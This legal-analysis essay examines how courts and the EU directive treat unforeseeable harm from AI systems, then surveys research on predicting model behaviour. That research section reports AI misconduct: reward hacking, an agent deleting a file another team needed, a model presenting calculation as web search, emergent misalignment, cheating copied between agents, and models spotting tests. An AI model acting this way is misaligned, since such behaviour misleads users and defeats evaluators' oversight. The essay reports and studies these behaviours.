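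Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault because it had released a system that it knew would sometimes make false statements. The judge rejected this argument because it would make OpenAI liable for any error, however careful it had been, and because Walters had offered no evidence of what a more careful developer would have done. The judge also found that a reader who had seen ChatGPT's warnings would not have taken the statement as fact, and that Walters had suffered no loss, so his claim would have failed even if he had proved carelessness. This is only one trial court's ruling, but it partly answers Karnow's worry. This general kind of harm was entirely foreseeable, but OpenAI still won because Walters had to identify something it should have done differently.

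California has dealt with arguments like the airline's by statute. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis written before the bill passed, cites the Air Canada case as an attempt at such a defence and identifies none that had succeeded. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, fearing that judges might read it as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of other people.

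Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code bars only the defence that the AI system "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still present any other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability or someone else's share of the fault.

In the stove case, the developer could still call engineers to explain the chain of computation to a California jury and argue that no reasonable developer would have expected a fire. It could also blame the deployer that connected the agent to the stove. The statute does not specify how broadly the jury should describe the accident.

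## How product and strict liability treat dangers that could not be known

The resident burned in the stove fire may not want to argue about how careful the developer was. A product liability claim avoids much of that argument because it concerns the condition of the product, and a maker can lose even if it took every reasonable precaution. But most courts and legislatures have decided that, at least in some kinds of cases, a maker should not have to pay for a danger that nobody could have discovered when the product went on sale. Foreseeability therefore still matters in a form of liability that was meant to apply without it.

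### Which kind of defect a learned behaviour is

American courts recognise three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one copy, such as a crack in a bottle. A design defect is a danger that every copy shares because of its design. The third kind is the maker's failure to warn people about a danger.

California's Supreme Court uses two alternative tests for defective design, restated in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991). A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use, or if the design's danger outweighs its benefits. Many other states follow the American Law Institute's Third Restatement. Its 1998 volume on products generally requires the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks.

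Suppose the household agent learned in training to switch on the stove at night. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, and nobody intended the agent to start fires. Every home receives an exact copy of the same weights, so no copy is flawed compared with the others. But if the company's specification forbids the agent to leave a heating appliance on unattended, the resident's lawyer could argue that the whole production run is defective, as when a factory fills every can from a contaminated vat. This argument could help the resident because a manufacturer is liable for a manufacturing defect even if nobody could have known about it.

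Courts will probably resist the resident's argument that the output was a manufacturing defect. When an engineer miscalculates the strength of a ladder, nobody intends the ladder to break, but lawyers still call the fault a design defect. If lack of intent were enough to make something a manufacturing defect, any unwanted output would qualify. The agent's randomness helps the resident's argument a little, because a night when the agent lights the stove, if that happens one night in 100,000, is somewhat like the one cracked bottle in a batch. But a cracked bottle differs physically from the others, whereas the agent has the same weights every night.

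A design claim fits better, even though no design document describes the habit, because the developer chose the training objective, the devices the agent could reach and the checks on what it did. The resident can propose a check on the stove as the alternative design without explaining the model's weights. Proposing an alternative is much harder when no simple check would have caught the problem. If a medical chatbot recommends a slightly wrong dose, the patient may have to show that different training would have produced a safer model, and may have to train one to prove it conclusively.

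### Dangers that nobody could have discovered

Much of the American law on unknowable dangers comes from asbestos cases. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), workers and the families of dead workers sued companies that had allegedly sold asbestos products without warnings before the 1960s. The companies replied that doctors had thought only workers in asbestos textile mills were in danger, because they breathed far more dust than people in places such as shipyards. The two sides disputed what the industry had known, but New Jersey's Supreme Court assumed that the companies were right about the science so that it could rule on their argument, which lawyers call the state-of-the-art defence. The court unanimously held that such ignorance was not a defence.

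Justice Pashman wrote that the companies were in effect pleading that they had not been careless, which was irrelevant to strict liability. He reasoned that makers can insure against injuries and add the cost to their prices, so that the people who profit from a product or use it pay for the harm it does. He also argued that makers can influence the state of scientific knowledge, because it depends partly on how much they spend on safety research, and that a maker that has to pay for undiscovered dangers has a reason to look for them. He doubted that jurors could work out what scientists could have discovered in a given year, as opposed to what they did discover.

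The point about research applies even more strongly to AI developers. Any scientist could obtain asbestos and test it, but usually only the developer and the testers it invites can examine a new model before release, so they largely determine what anyone knows about it. Accepting ignorance as a complete defence would therefore reward developers for testing less.

Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the same court retreated from *Beshada*. Carol Ann Feldman's father, a doctor, had given her the antibiotic Declomycin from 1960, when she was a baby, until the end of 1963, and her teeth had turned grey. The court held that a maker must warn only of dangers that it knew about, or could have known about from information reasonably available when it distributed the product. Justice Schreiber wrote that a warning about an unknowable danger "warns one of nothing". The court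 did not overrule *Beshada*, but limited it to its own circumstances.

Feldman nevertheless won a new trial. In November 1962 Lederle, the maker of Declomycin, had proposed to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a warning about tooth discoloration for all its drugs of this type. It then sold Declomycin without the warning for about another year. The FDA had at first objected that there was little evidence about Declomycin in particular, but the court did not excuse Lederle on that ground. The court also required the maker to prove that the information was not reasonably available, and expected it to know what an expert in the field would know. That knowledge can come from complaints by doctors and customers as well as from published research.

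California reached a similar position in *Anderson*. Carl Anderson, an electrician, blamed his lung disease on asbestos at a naval shipyard in Long Beach, where he worked from 1941 to 1976. The court held that the makers could present evidence that nobody could have known of the danger. Without that defence, the court reasoned, a maker would become "the virtual insurer" of its product's safe use. In an earlier case about prescription drugs, it had worried that companies would stop developing new products if later discoveries could make them liable. Most states that have considered the question also allow such evidence in failure-to-warn cases, though Hawaii's courts have held that it is irrelevant to strict liability.

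A maker that knew of a small risk and reasonably decided not to mention it may defeat a negligence claim but still lose under the strict liability rule in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp*. That rule applies only to warnings, as Justice Broussard stressed in his separate opinion. California jurors may use hindsight when they weigh a design's dangers against its benefits, so someone injured there by an AI agent's unprecedented behaviour might do better to challenge the agent's design than the lack of a warning.

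*Feldman* and *Anderson* protect a developer only if the danger itself was unknowable, and lawyers will disagree about how specifically to describe that danger. Nobody could have warned that this agent would misread a recipe and light this stove. But a warning that the agent may operate kitchen appliances without being asked would be useful, because the resident could disconnect the stove.

### When the danger becomes known after the sale

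A maker that could not have known of a danger when it sold a product may still have to warn people after learning of it. *Feldman* requires the maker to take reasonable steps to tell buyers and, for a prescription drug, the doctors who prescribe it. Under the Third Restatement, this duty depends on whether a reasonable seller would have warned people, given how serious the danger is and whether the seller can identify and reach those at risk. American courts much less often require a maker to recall or repair a product if no regulator has ordered it to.

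Developers are unusually well placed to give such warnings. Lederle had to contact doctors all over the country. The developer of an agent that runs on its own servers can notify every customer at once, or block the behaviour for all of them overnight. It may also have logs showing the behaviour before anyone complains. If the developer leaves such an agent running after the first fire, its position is close to Lederle's in 1963, and it cannot defend itself over a second fire by arguing that nobody could have predicted the first.

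A developer that has published its model's weights can still issue a warning, but it cannot change the copies that other people have downloaded.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

All this assumes that an AI system is a product. Many American courts have refused to treat words and ideas as products, so they don't hold the publisher of a dangerous book strictly liable the way they would the maker of a dangerous ladder. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a federal judge in Florida considered how this applies to a chatbot.

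Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app on which people talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, when he was 14, and became attached to chatbots based on *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google for negligence, product liability and other wrongs. The defendants moved to dismiss the case, and in deciding that motion the judge had to assume Garcia's factual allegations were true.

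On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to continue. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app itself, but not for those about the ideas or expressions in it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks, the lack of any way for users to exclude indecent content, and characters that imitated human mannerisms such as stuttering. The judge relied partly on an earlier Florida decision that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product, in a case brought by someone who said the app had distracted the driver who hit them.

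This approach largely avoids the problem of unanticipated output. People at the company chose to release the app without an age check, even though nobody there chose the sentences that the chatbot wrote to Setzer. Judge Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. She also found a duty on the negligence claim, because the defendants had allegedly known of the dangers and had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app. A claim based only on what a chatbot wrote, and not on any design choice, would be much weaker under her ruling.

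The defendants also argued that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. Judge Conway was not prepared to accept this so early in the case. She quoted US Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked in another case whether a human being makes any expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to a large language model. Thaler had lost his copyright claim because there was no human author, and a similar absence made it harder for the companies in *Garcia* to defend themselves.

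No higher court reviewed the ruling. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the parties had 90 days to finalise the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case. Fortune (2026) reported that the agreement covered several families' lawsuits, its terms were undisclosed, and the filings contained no admission of liability. *Garcia* is therefore one trial judge's view of what Florida law allows a claimant to argue, and no jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused Setzer's death.

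### Europe's development risk defence

The European Union has had strict product liability since a 1985 directive, a type of law that each member state must write into its own legislation. The directive gave producers a development risk defence, under which they are not liable if scientific and technical knowledge, when they put the product into circulation, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is the European version of the state-of-the-art defence, and it covers design as well as warnings.

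The main decision on how much a producer must know is *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997). Britain's statute allowed the defence if a producer of similar products could not have been expected to discover the defect. The European Commission complained that this turned strict liability into negligence, because it depended on what a reasonable producer would do. The Court of Justice rejected the complaint, partly because no British court had yet read the statute in that way. But it interpreted the defence strictly, presuming that the producer had the most advanced knowledge in existence, whatever the normal practice in the industry.

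The one qualification is that the knowledge must have been accessible. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court, gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes a finding in Chinese in a local journal that does not circulate outside the region. A European producer could hardly be expected to know of it. He also thought that a single scientific opinion that a product is dangerous makes the danger foreseeable, even if most experts disagree.

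An English judge, Mr Justice Burton, narrowed the defence further in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). More than a hundred people had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of the period they had no test to identify the infected bags. Burton held that the defence did not apply, because a defect known to occur in a product is no longer undiscoverable, even if nobody can find it in a particular bag. In 1999, a court in Amsterdam had accepted the defence in a case about HIV-infected blood.

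If courts follow the English decision, developers will seldom be able to use the defence for well-known kinds of failure. A developer cannot predict which medical question its chatbot will answer with an invented dose, just as the blood service could not tell which bag was infected, but it is well known that chatbots invent information. The defence would cover only kinds of failure that no accessible research had described.

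### The 2024 directive

The EU has replaced its 1985 rules with *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which applies to products put on the market after 8 December 2026. Products already on the market by then stay under the old rules. But if an AI system later changes substantially, through an update or its own continued learning, it counts as newly supplied when it changes.

In Europe, the new directive settles the main question in *Garcia* by treating software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. It also treats AI developers as manufacturers. If a company builds another company's defective model into its own product, an injured person can claim the whole loss from either company. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

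The European Union's new directive still leaves unclear whether a chatbot's bad advice makes it a defective product. In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, the EU states that information is not a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product, although its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. If a chatbot gives the same advice, its publisher will compare it to the newspaper, and the injured user will reply that the defect lies in the software that generates the advice. No court has yet had to choose between these arguments under the new directive.

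A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Under Article 7(2)(c), judges must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product's safety. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. Listing every conceivable side effect does not make an unsafe product safe, so a developer could not avoid liability just by warning that its agent may do anything.

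The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive makes this easier. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court then presumes a defect in any of these situations:

- the developer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule that protects against this kind of damage;
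- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary circumstances, as when a glass bottle explodes.

In technically complex cases, the court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if these would be excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity. A claimant need not explain how an AI system works, or even why its characteristics make proof difficult. The developer can rebut all these presumptions. In the example of the resident's burnt kitchen, an agent switching on the stove at night for no reason is probably an obvious malfunction, and the developer would have to explain it.

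### The defence while the maker keeps control

Article 11 keeps the development risk defence, but the defence is less useful to companies that can still change their products. A manufacturer remains in control of a product as long as it can supply software updates. A company normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market, but not if the defect is due to software still under its control. A carmaker therefore can't avoid liability for such software by arguing that the car was safe when it left the factory and only later began to behave dangerously.

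The new directive also changes the date for judging what was knowable. The old one used the moment of sale, and the new one adds the period of the manufacturer's control. A danger that became discoverable a year after the sale can therefore defeat the defence if the developer could still send updates. Article 11 is drafted a little loosely, since it refers to the time of sale "or" the period of control, and a developer might argue that it can choose the earlier date. The matching recital mentions only the period of control, which suggests that the legislators did not intend to offer a choice.

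Whether a defect could have been discovered depends on how it is described. Suppose an agent develops a dangerous habit that no researcher had ever seen. The developer will call the habit the defect and say that nobody could have found it. The victim will reply that the developer knew its design let the agent develop dangerous habits with nothing to stop them, and that this design was the defect. The recital about unexpected behaviour favours the victim in this old dispute over the level of description. But recitals do not bind courts as articles do, and if judges always accepted the victim's description, the defence would hardly ever apply to a learning system. Judges may well reserve the defence for cases in which science did not know of the physical danger, as with the cover in *Doughty v Turner*.

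Member states may keep existing exclusions of the defence if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026, and they may introduce new ones for specific categories of product if the public interest justifies it. A state could in principle exclude the defence for household agents. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude the defence entirely, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products.

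### Losses outside the directive and progress in national law

The directive covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for property used exclusively for work. Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not enough by themselves for a claim. The directive would not compensate Sebastian Heyneman, whose agent committed him to a sponsorship he could not afford, or a job applicant whom a biased hiring agent rejected, or a company whose files an agent deleted. They would have to rely on contract, negligence or other national law, because the Commission withdrew its separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

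Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own law. According to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Twelve states had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven more, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps. In September, Baird (2026) found no public sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. According to CMS's *Transposition Time*, Northern Ireland must also adopt the rules, although the rest of the United Kingdom need not.

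The deadline matters because an injured person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If an agent starts a fire in a country that has missed the deadline, the resident may have to sue under a statute that implements the 1985 rules. Judges will interpret that statute as closely to the new directive as its wording permits. The national laws also differ slightly. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts seem to make it easier to trigger the presumptions for complex cases, and that it is unclear whether the directive allows this.

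### Other strict liability that depends on foresight

Strict liability outside product law often requires foreseeability too. American courts impose it on a few activities, such as blasting, that remain very dangerous even when people take care. Under the Third Restatement, the danger must be foreseeable and highly significant, and the activity must not be in common use. Even then, the defendant pays only for the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous, so the demolition company in Calo's column would not pay for the mink. Using a household agent is unlikely to qualify, since ordinary people use such agents for everyday chores and simple checks can remove much of the danger.

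English law has a comparable rule, from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), for dangerous things that escape from someone's land. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), workers at a tannery spilled small amounts of a solvent for years, and it seeped through the floor and reached a borehole more than a mile away. After new drinking water standards came in, the water company that owned the borehole had to find another source, which cost about £1 million. The House of Lords held that the tannery was not liable, because nobody at the time of the spills could have foreseen this type of damage. A supervisor might have expected fumes to overcome somebody, but not that traces of solvent would make distant water unfit to supply.

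By the time of the trial, the danger was known and solvent was still seeping into the water. Lord Goff nevertheless refused to make the tannery pay for the continuing pollution, because the solvent had passed beyond its control. A developer that has published its model's weights could make a similar argument about a danger discovered later, but one that runs the model on its own servers could not, because it still controls the model.

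Animals are perhaps a closer comparison, because they act by themselves. Someone who keeps a tiger must pay if it mauls a visitor, even if they were careful. A dog's owner traditionally has to pay without proof of carelessness only if they knew that the dog was unusually dangerous, although many American states have changed this rule by statute. If courts treated AI agents like dogs, a developer's tests could establish that knowledge. For example, if an agent lit a stove in a simulated house, the developer would know about the tendency and would have to pay for any later fire the agent caused. The drawback is that a developer could avoid this liability by not running such tests.

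In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), three horses in Devon were frightened by something nobody ever identified. They broke out of their field and ran onto a main road, where one collided with a car. Their keepers had not been careless, but the House of Lords held them liable by three votes to two, under a statute on animals, because horses are known to behave in this way when they panic. The driver did not have to show what had frightened the horses. A similar rule for AI would let a claimant succeed by proving that agents of this sort are known to behave dangerously in certain conditions, even if no engineer could explain why one did so in a particular case.

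Employers also pay for their employees' wrongs even when they were not careless themselves. In *Bushey v. United States* (1968), a Coast Guard sailor returned drunk to his ship in a floating dry dock and turned the wheels that controlled the dock's valves. The dock partly sank, and the ship fell against its wall. No one could have predicted that particular act, and the sailor had no reason to do it. Judge Henry Friendly still held the government liable. He thought that an employer should pay for accidents characteristic of its activities, and that sailors who return drunk from shore leave may well damage something around the ship. The government would not have had to pay if the sailor had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking.

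Friendly's test uses foreseeability to separate the risks of an enterprise from the risks of life in general, not to decide whether anyone should have taken a precaution. Applied to AI, it would favour victims, because taking unexpected routes to a goal is about as characteristic of AI agents as drinking was of sailors. But an employer is normally liable only if the employee has committed a wrong, and an AI agent cannot commit one because it is not a legal person. A court would have to ask whether the agent's act would have been wrongful if a person had done it, which is close to what Abbott proposes.

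### The garage under American and European law

In Calo's story, a hybrid car teaches itself to run its engine overnight, and the exhaust kills the household. In an American court the family would claim a design defect, because every car of that model had the same freedom to experiment with its engine. A manufacturing defect claim would probably fail, since the car left the factory as its makers intended. A carbon monoxide sensor, or a rule against starting the engine in a closed garage without a driver, would have been a cheap alternative. The makers' argument that they never foresaw asphyxiation would be as weak here as in negligence, especially because, by the time Calo wrote, drivers had died after leaving cars with keyless ignition running at home. The family should win, even in states that require the risk to have been foreseeable.

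Under the new directive, the claimants would reach the same result with less effort. They would not have to propose an alternative design. A parked car that starts itself and runs all night looks like an obvious malfunction, so the court would presume a defect and the makers would have to rebut it. The makers could not escape liability because the car learned this behaviour a month after the sale, provided they could still update its software. The development risk defence would fail because the danger of exhaust was already known.

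The two systems differ more if the danger is new. Suppose the software had instead found an unusual way of charging the battery that released a poisonous gas no scientist knew the battery could produce. In most American states a failure-to-warn claim would fail, and a design claim under the Third Restatement probably would too, because the risk was not foreseeable. In California the family could still ask the jury to judge the design with hindsight. In most of Europe, though not in Finland, the makers could plead the development risk defence, and the outcome would depend on whether the court regarded the defect as the unknown gas or as the software's freedom to experiment.

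Suppose doctors had published a report of a first poisoning in March, and the family died in June. The European makers would probably lose the defence, because the danger had become discoverable while they could still update the cars. In most American states, those suing over the deaths would have to show that a reasonable carmaker would have learned of the March case and warned owners before June.

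## Experiments on how far model behaviour can be predicted

Negligence law, the American rules on warnings and Europe's development risk defence all depend partly on what a developer could have known before release. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that people cannot predict harmful AI behaviour by instinct, because AI systems often differ from people in unexpected ways. What anyone can foresee therefore depends largely on how carefully the developer has investigated the system, and Rane thinks developers currently have little incentive to investigate. Researchers have begun to measure how much developers could learn by investigating.

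### Whether abilities appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, reported that some abilities of language models seemed to appear abruptly as developers trained larger ones. For example, models got almost no three-digit sums right until they reached a certain size, when scores rose steeply. The researchers called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. A developer accused of carelessness could cite this finding in its defence.

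Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps come partly from the way researchers keep score. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and a model gets credit only if every digit is correct. If the model is equally likely to get each digit right, and its errors are independent, the scores look like this:

| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
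|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model gradually gets better at individual digits, but a score that counts only fully correct answers stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Anyone who had tracked accuracy on individual digits would have seen the ability developing. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic tests by how far each answer was from the correct one, the curves became much smoother.

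This removes only part of the surprise. Nine correct digits don't help someone who needs the right total if another digit is wrong. An agent that tries to break into a computer also has to get every step right, so its capacity for harm may jump even if each underlying skill improves gradually. And a developer can track those skills only if somebody has thought of the ability beforehand.

Some forecasts of a large model's performance, based on smaller models, have been accurate. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text. It also forecast GPT-4's score on a set of programming problems, but acknowledged that other abilities remained hard to predict.

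For liability, however, the developer's most important decision is usually whether to release the model. By then the developer can test the finished model directly, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so a court would mostly want to know how well such tests predict how the model will behave when customers use it.

### Forecasting faults before release

OpenAI has published an unusually direct test of this. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that works in four steps:

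1. Take a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model, with identifying details removed.
2. Cut each conversation off after a message from the user, and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use another model to count the replies that show each known kind of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool.
4. After release, make the same count in real conversations and compare.

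The researchers applied the method to four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. They registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the method and filed new forecasts in April, and nobody on the team looked at the real results until the day after filing. The final forecasts were therefore blind, though some of the work came after release.

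The method predicted large changes well. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method forecast the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 cases that could be compared with OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts, which got 7 right. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the typical error as a factor of 1.5, so if 10 replies in 100,000 were bad, the forecast might have been 15 or about 7.

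Some errors were much larger. The largest for GPT-5.4 was in the forecast for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between their simulation and the real service, and estimate that without those differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

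The simulation also failed overall to beat the much simpler forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. The simulation did better mainly where the rates of misbehaviour had changed a lot. This makes it harder for a developer to claim ignorance, because the previous model's record is a fairly good forecast and is easy to check.

Calculator hacking also tests whether developers can find a fault that nobody has thought to look for. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later ran an automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour on a simulated release of that model, the search found calculator hacking. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common fault, which the researchers already knew was there.

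OpenAI now uses the method. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes a section forecasting misaligned behaviour in the company's internal coding agents. As such tests become routine, large developers will find it harder to argue that reasonable care did not require them.

People outside a company can make rougher forecasts from public data. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An injured person's expert could use the same approach to estimate what the developer would have found.

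### Emergent misalignment

Developers and deployers often fine-tune a finished model, training it further on a small set of examples to change how it does a task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and receives code with a security flaw and no warning about it. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming. It sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested dangerous activities to users who said they were bored.

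The researchers called this emergent misalignment. On eight questions they selected, about 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with almost none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was much lower on a wider set of questions. They also trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the users' requests to give a legitimate purpose for it, such as a class on computer security. That model showed almost none of the effect, so the flawed code alone cannot explain it.

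Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident. Before publishing, they surveyed other researchers, who found the results highly surprising. This is better evidence that experts did not foresee an outcome than most defendants could offer, because people who already know an outcome tend to think they would have guessed it.

Later work has partly explained the effect. Researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that they associated with morally dubious characters, and this pattern was stronger in the misaligned models. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied why misaligned models answer some questions far worse than others. They could predict how well aligned a model's answer to a question would be after the narrow training from its internal activity on that question before the training. They also varied the training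 schedule, but found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned on other questions.

Learning to cheat is another cause, besides insecure code. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports that Anthropic published research in August on models that had learned to cheat during training and later misbehaved in more serious ways.

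The date of a discovery like this matters a good deal in law. Suppose a company had fine-tuned its customer-service agent on careless code in 2024, and the agent had then told a customer to take a dangerous dose of a medicine. The company could fairly have argued that no expert would have connected the code with the advice. The same argument would be weak in 2026, because a reasonable developer would know about the published research and would ask a fine-tuned model some ordinary questions before letting customers use it.

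### Whether a fabrication can be calculated

Court cases invented by chatbots are probably the best-known unanticipated AI outputs. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* that these inventions are not entirely random, and that it is possible to calculate when a model will switch from sound legal analysis to fabrication.

They demonstrate this on a drastically simplified language model. It has a single attention head, the component that sets how much weight each earlier piece of text receives, and it always produces the highest-scoring option. Its text comes in four types, each of which the researchers represent by a pair of numbers:

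- neutral facts: (0.4, −0.3)
- correct legal analysis: (0.8, 0)
- an unusual legal question: (−0.2, −0.2)
- fabrication: (0.9, 0.5)

At each step the model adds up all the text so far into a total, (x, y), giving more weight to pieces that resemble the latest one. A type of text scores highly if its numbers match the total. Correct analysis scores 0.8x and fabrication scores 0.9x + 0.5y, so fabrication overtakes correct analysis once 0.1x + 0.5y exceeds zero.

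The example follows *Mata v. Avianca*. The lawyer's prompt consists of a fact, two pieces of an unusual question and another fact. The model repeats two facts and then starts on correct analysis. By this point y is about −2, which keeps the fabrication score, 0.1x + 0.5y, down. Each piece of correct analysis adds about 1.5 to x and leaves y unchanged. The score is about −0.06 after five pieces and rises above zero, to about 0.10, after six. The model then invents a case.

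Restrepo and colleagues conclude that fabrication is a foreseeable engineering risk. They add that the six correct passages make it more dangerous, since a lawyer who finds the first few paragraphs sound may stop checking. Both points are sensible, but the calculation does little to support them. The researchers chose the numbers themselves, and they acknowledge that real models have many layers and billions of parameters. Nobody can yet use the same calculation to predict which paragraph a commercial chatbot will get wrong.

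The example also fits poorly with their explanation that unusual questions destabilise the model. Replacing the two pieces of the unusual question with ordinary facts and repeating the arithmetic puts the invented case after four correct passages instead of six. The best evidence that lawyers can foresee fabricated citations is that such citations keep appearing. Restrepo and colleagues list incidents in Australia, Canada and several American courts.

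### Predicting a rate and predicting an event

In December 2026 the testing company Gray Swan published figures from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests 20 models on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. This kind of cheating, usually called reward hacking, means getting a good score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. According to Faisal, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

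Even at the lowest rate, some cheating is almost certain if people use the agent enough. If the agent has a chance p of cheating in each run, the chance that it never cheats in n runs is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so the chance that it cheats at least once is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. With p = 0.008 and n = 1,000, this is 99.97%, and the expected number of cases is about eight. At the highest rate, 62.8%, it takes only eight runs to reach roughly the same certainty.

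Nobody could predict which eight of the thousand runs would go wrong, or what the agent would do in them. A developer's engineers could truthfully testify that they had not predicted the cheat in run 614, and the other side could reply that they must have expected several cheats among the thousand runs. Matthias dismissed such statistical knowledge, but it was enough to make the English blood service pay for its infected bags of blood.

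GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate of 0.8% comes from a limited number of runs, so the true rate could be quite different. For Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%, Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. But even if GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate were a tenth of the published one, the chance of at least one cheat would still be about 55% in 1,000 runs and 99.97% in 10,000.

A developer can use the same formula to work out how much testing it needs. If a fine-tuned model gives misaligned answers to 20% of certain questions, as Betley's did, a tester who asks twenty of them has about a 99% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

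This assumes that every run has the same chance of a cheat and that runs are independent, so a cheat in one does not change the chance of a cheat in another. Both assumptions can fail in real use. An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that the agent cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A business whose work never resembles that scenario might then see no cheating in 1,000 runs, while one whose work always does might see 200 cases.

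Agents that work together can also copy each other's cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In one experiment, 34% of agents cheated even after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected.

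Copying makes cases of cheating come in clusters. Suppose an office runs its 1,000 tasks in 100 teams of ten, and in each team either every agent cheats or none does, with the same 0.8% chance for each team. The average is still eight cases, but the chance of seeing any falls to about 55%, and when cheating happens there are at least ten cases at once. The agents in Vaid's experiments did not copy this perfectly. But copying probably raises the average rate too, so a test of agents working alone may badly understate how often agents in a team will cheat.

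A cheating rate gives a court a rough starting figure for P, the probability of injury, in Learned Hand's comparison. Most cheats hurt nobody, so the court would also need an estimate of how often a cheat does harm, such as deleting a file or starting a fire. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models and found that simple changes to the test environment cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of about 88%, without making the agents worse at their tasks. A developer that knew the rate and did not try such precautions would need a good reason.

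### What tests can miss

Models can often distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort records of its own work into tests and real conversations. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. In tests for scheming, meaning the secret pursuit of aims that the developer did not intend, the model's written reasoning included the possibility that this was a test of its alignment in 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real conversations.

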